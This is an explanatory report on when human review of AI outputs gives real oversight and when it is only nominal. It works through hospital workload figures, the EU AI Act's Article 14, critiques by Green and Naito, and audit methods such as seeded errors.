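Because the terms multiply, moderate weaknesses compound quickly. If the share reviewed, the sensitivity and the share of flags acted on are each 70 percent, review stops only 34 percent of faults. If any of them is zero, review stops no faults. Catching a fault also prevents no further harm if a later check would have found it. For example, if a pharmacist would have noticed a wrong dose anyway, the doctor who flagged it saved some time but did not prevent an injury.

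### The conditions and the terms they affect

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. They name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and practical ability to intervene. The EDPS paper instead uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024), which leave out time but require reviewers to want to reduce risk. Neither list includes independence or feedback, but the EDPS paper discusses both elsewhere.

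| Condition | Term it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Competence | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
| Access to evidence | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
| Time | Share reviewed, or sensitivity |
| Independence from the AI and from colleagues | Sensitivity |
| Authority to refuse | Share of flags acted on |
| Practical means to intervene | Share of flags acted on |
| Feedback on missed errors | Sensitivity over time |

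**Competence.** Reviewers need to know both the subject and how the AI tends to fail. A doctor may know a lot about fever in babies but not that a chatbot often omits emergency warnings. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which encountering failures during training reduced automation bias.

Reviewers need access to evidence beyond the output, because some faults are invisible in the output itself. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. They could not have found these by rereading the AI-generated version more carefully.

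An AI's explanation of its own answer is a poor substitute for outside evidence. The EDPS reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The EDPS also cites research that found explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly on difficult tasks, so the effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether it prompts people to check the AI's answer.

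**Independence.** The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though this did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds once the AI had become unreliable. A second reviewer can help more if the two work separately. If each reviewer finds 60 percent of faults, their misses are unrelated, and either can stop an output, together they stop 84 percent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts the output unread half the time, they stop 72 percent. Even when they work separately, review takes twice as long, and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent for each reviewer becomes nearly 6 percent for the pair.

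**Authority to refuse.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Advisers who expect a manager to reject their objections also have little reason to look for errors, so weak authority can lower sensitivity.

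Incentives can also undermine expert review. Staff who checked debt notices for Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, had the power and understanding to override it, but their managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals, mainly on hiring and lending decisions. Participants followed fair AI recommendations no more than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer may therefore see a fault and let it through because doing so suits the employer.

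**Reviewers need practical means to intervene.** A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. Hopkins recounts that the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. If the lawyer's account is right, he caught the fault but nobody acted on his warning. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version of a document, so that nobody can substitute another version unnoticed.

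Reviewers who never learn what they missed can't correct their habits, and their attention tends to fade when faults are rare. Some X-ray security systems address both problems by inserting fake threats into the images at unpredictable times. The screener finds out immediately whether they caught each one.

### Skimming everything or sampling some

Suppose a hospital's AI writes 400 reports a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 80 hours, but two reviewers working eight-hour days have only 16. They can spend 2.4 minutes on each report or properly review 80 of them, one in five. At 250 words a minute, 2.4 minutes is enough to read a 600-word report once, with no time left to check it.

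If 5 percent of the 400 daily reports are faulty, there are 20 faulty reports a day. A random fifth of the reports contains four of them on average. If a full review finds 80 percent of faulty reports and the hospital acts on every flag, fully reviewing that fifth stops an average of 3.2 a day. Skimming all 400 stops more if it finds more than 16 percent of the faulty reports (3.2 of 20).

Skimming would pass that mark if a fault were equally likely to turn up in any minute of checking, as Lijo assumed in calculating how much checking is worthwhile. A reviewer who finds 80 percent of faults in 12 minutes would find 28 percent in 2.4 minutes, so skimming would stop 5.5 faults a day. Lijo's results with an AI reviewer also favour spreading the effort, because one lookup per brief caught nearly three times as many faults as checking every figure in one of every nine briefs would have.

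Skimming every output does much worse when checking has a slow first step. If opening and reading a patient's record takes four minutes, a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per output will find none of the faults that can only be found by reading the record. A reviewer who fully checked a fifth of the outputs would still find some of those faults.

The hospital can also choose which fifth to review. With the figures above, fully reviewing that fifth beats skimming if it contains more than about a third of all the faults. The EDPS recommends checking more outputs where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that people whose cases nobody selects may suffer unnoticed errors, especially if the system works badly for their group. Part of the sample should therefore be random, so that reviewers can find faults where nobody expected them.

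A random sample also shows how often the AI is wrong. In five days, the reviewers would fully check 400 reports and find about 16 faults, or 4 percent (95 percent interval about 2 to 6 percent). If the developers used the results to halve the fault rate, they would prevent 10 faults a day, more than the reviewers could stop by either method. Sampling also leaves a more accurate record, because 320 reports a day go out marked as unreviewed, whereas skimming puts an expert's approval on nearly all 400.

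To review every report properly, the hospital would need to add eight reviewers or limit the AI to 80 reports a day. Either might cancel the savings that led it to use AI. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but needs fifteen minutes of checking by experienced staff. An organisation using such a tool saves time only if its staff cut the checking short.

### What happens when volume keeps exceeding capacity

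Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can check. Substantive review is possible only if

number of outputs × time needed for each ≤ reviewers' available time

The hospital needs 4,800 minutes of review time a day and has 960. Naito assumes that people or organisations remain accountable for errors, that reviewing capacity grows slowly, and that anyone can submit more material with little effort. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload must eventually overtake capacity. Extra reviewers only delay this. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays it by 2.6 years.

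Under the same assumptions as before, skimming would have these results as the number of reports rises:

| Reports a day | Minutes for each | Faulty reports | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 20 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 40 | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.24 | 200 | 6.3 | 193.7 |

The two reviewers can stop at most about 6.4 faults a day, however many reports the AI writes. As volume grows, the share they stop falls from 80 percent to 3 percent, so review becomes nominal gradually, not as soon as volume passes capacity. Naito points out that institutions keep approving work and reporting normal throughput as this happens, so they still appear to function from the outside.

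Evidence from patent offices supports the gradual version, in which review gets worse as reviewers have less time. When promotion reduces examiners' hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. The evidence doesn't show that review stops working. Naito describes the inequality itself as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

The argument applies better to patent offices, courts and scientific journals than to hospitals. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls its own caseload. A hospital that can't review 400 reports a day can have the AI write fewer, but a patent office can't easily refuse applications.

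Naito answers the objection that better AI will make fewer errors by pointing out that if the number of applications triples while the error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half. That is correct, but there would also be about three times as many useful applications, so the total number of errors isn't the only thing that matters.

Naito also argues that AI can't solve the problem by checking AI, because somebody must verify the AI that does the checking. But human reviewers need testing too, and researchers can test both by planting errors for them to find. Models have found far more of the errors planted in clinical trial reports than human reviewers did. If AI assistance increased reviewing capacity tenfold, a workload growing 30 percent a year would take almost nine years to catch up.

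### What Article 14 requires and when it applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Paragraph 4, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 14*, adds that overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

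Together, the articles cover competence, authority and the means to intervene, but they set no minimum time for reviewing an output and no minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch. The hospital's two reviewers could be well trained, aware of automation bias and free to reject any report, yet miss 14 or 15 faults a day because they have 2.4 minutes per report. A regulator might decide that such oversight isn't effective, or that the hospital hasn't given its staff the necessary support, but the articles provide no way to measure either.

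Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and the administration of justice
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

Systems in use before these dates must comply only if their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

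The technical standards that would define "effective" more precisely are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published. Developers who follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the standard on oversight required only training and an override button, a nominal sign-off could meet it.

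### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. People often fail to catch an algorithm's errors, but the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system and present it as safe without fixing it. The EDPS paper, which draws on Green, adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes, and that people tend to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

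The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve medical AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Price, a law professor whose work features in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), thinks this relies too much on individual clinicians. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls such oversight more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection, partly because constraints on clinicians prevent them from properly questioning the AI.

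Whether the rule helps depends largely on what the hospital would do without it. If the hospital would have used its AI anyway, two skimming reviewers prevent 5.5 faulty reports a day. If it adopted the AI only because it could promise expert review, the rule leads to 14.5 faulty AI reports a day that would not otherwise exist. That is a net harm unless doctors writing the reports themselves would have made at least as many mistakes. The Polish and Australian cases show that oversight can fail, but they don't show that officials adopted the systems because oversight was promised.

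The strongest reply to Green is that a rule can demand proof that oversight works. Laux (2023) proposes "institutionalised distrust", designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. As the EDPS describes it, organisations would have to justify using a system, involve several people in overseeing it, rotate some of them, and let affected people challenge decisions in court. They would also have to publish test results showing how well their oversight works. A hospital that had to publish a catch rate of 28 percent would struggle to reassure people by pointing to its reviewers' signatures.

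This reply answers Green's objection when a system is mostly sound and makes errors that a reviewer could recognise. It also fits the remedy the EDPS takes from Green, public evaluation and approval before anyone uses the system. It is less convincing when the system's purpose is the problem. Correcting scores one at a time can't fix software that is supposed to read job applicants' emotions, and the EDPS thinks such systems should be rejected outright. The EDPS also cites evidence that institutionalised distrust may not work if an organisation's own norms are biased, and Laux accepts that it would not guarantee risk-free AI.

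### Records that reveal a nominal sign-off

Organisations often keep records of approvals and review times, but most of these could come from either careful or careless reviewers:

| Record | Possible with real review | Possible with nominal sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every output approved | The AI is rarely wrong | Reviewers approve everything |
| Many outputs rejected | Reviewers find real faults | Reviewers reject sound outputs at random |
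| Short review times | Experts are checking easy outputs | Nobody is reading them |
| Long review times | Reviewers are checking sources | Reviewers leave the page open |
| High agreement between reviewers | They find the same faults | They approve everything |

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Suppose it made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were wrong. If officers overrode exactly those 50, no errors would remain. If they overrode 50 at random, they would correct two or three of the wrong ones and reverse about 47 of the right ones, leaving about 95 errors. They would have followed the system 95 percent of the time in either case.

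Nobody can read a two-page report in three seconds, so a review time that short proves that no review took place, but a longer time doesn't prove that the expert reviewed the report.

The most direct evidence that expert review is real oversight is how often reviewers catch errors seeded in their ordinary work. A seeded error should count as caught only if the review would have kept the faulty version from going out. Otherwise, the test would have given full marks to the Florida lawyer, who found the invented authorities but whose wrong draft was filed anyway. Seeded outputs that reviewers miss must be removed before they reach a patient. Reviewers may pay more attention if they know errors are being seeded, so the results apply only while the seeding continues.

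Measuring review by the defects found after approval avoids the problem of artificial faults. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies look back at how well they oversaw AI-generated research, including errors that escaped review. They expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies. Complaint counts are easier to collect but can mislead, because people may complain less even when just as many faults get through.

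A random audit of approved outputs is more reliable. Suppose reviewers approve about 4,000 outputs in a month and correctly reject 12 faulty ones. Other experts re-examine 200 of the approved outputs in full and find that four are faulty, which suggests that the reviewers approved about 80 faulty outputs in total. The reviewers therefore caught 12 of about 92 faulty outputs, or about 13 percent. The sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 6 to 35 percent, and it would be lower if the auditors also missed faulty outputs.

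Organisations also need a log of what happened to each flag, including who overruled it and which version they released. If reviewers catch most seeded faults but managers overrule half their flags, training the reviewers further won't help much.
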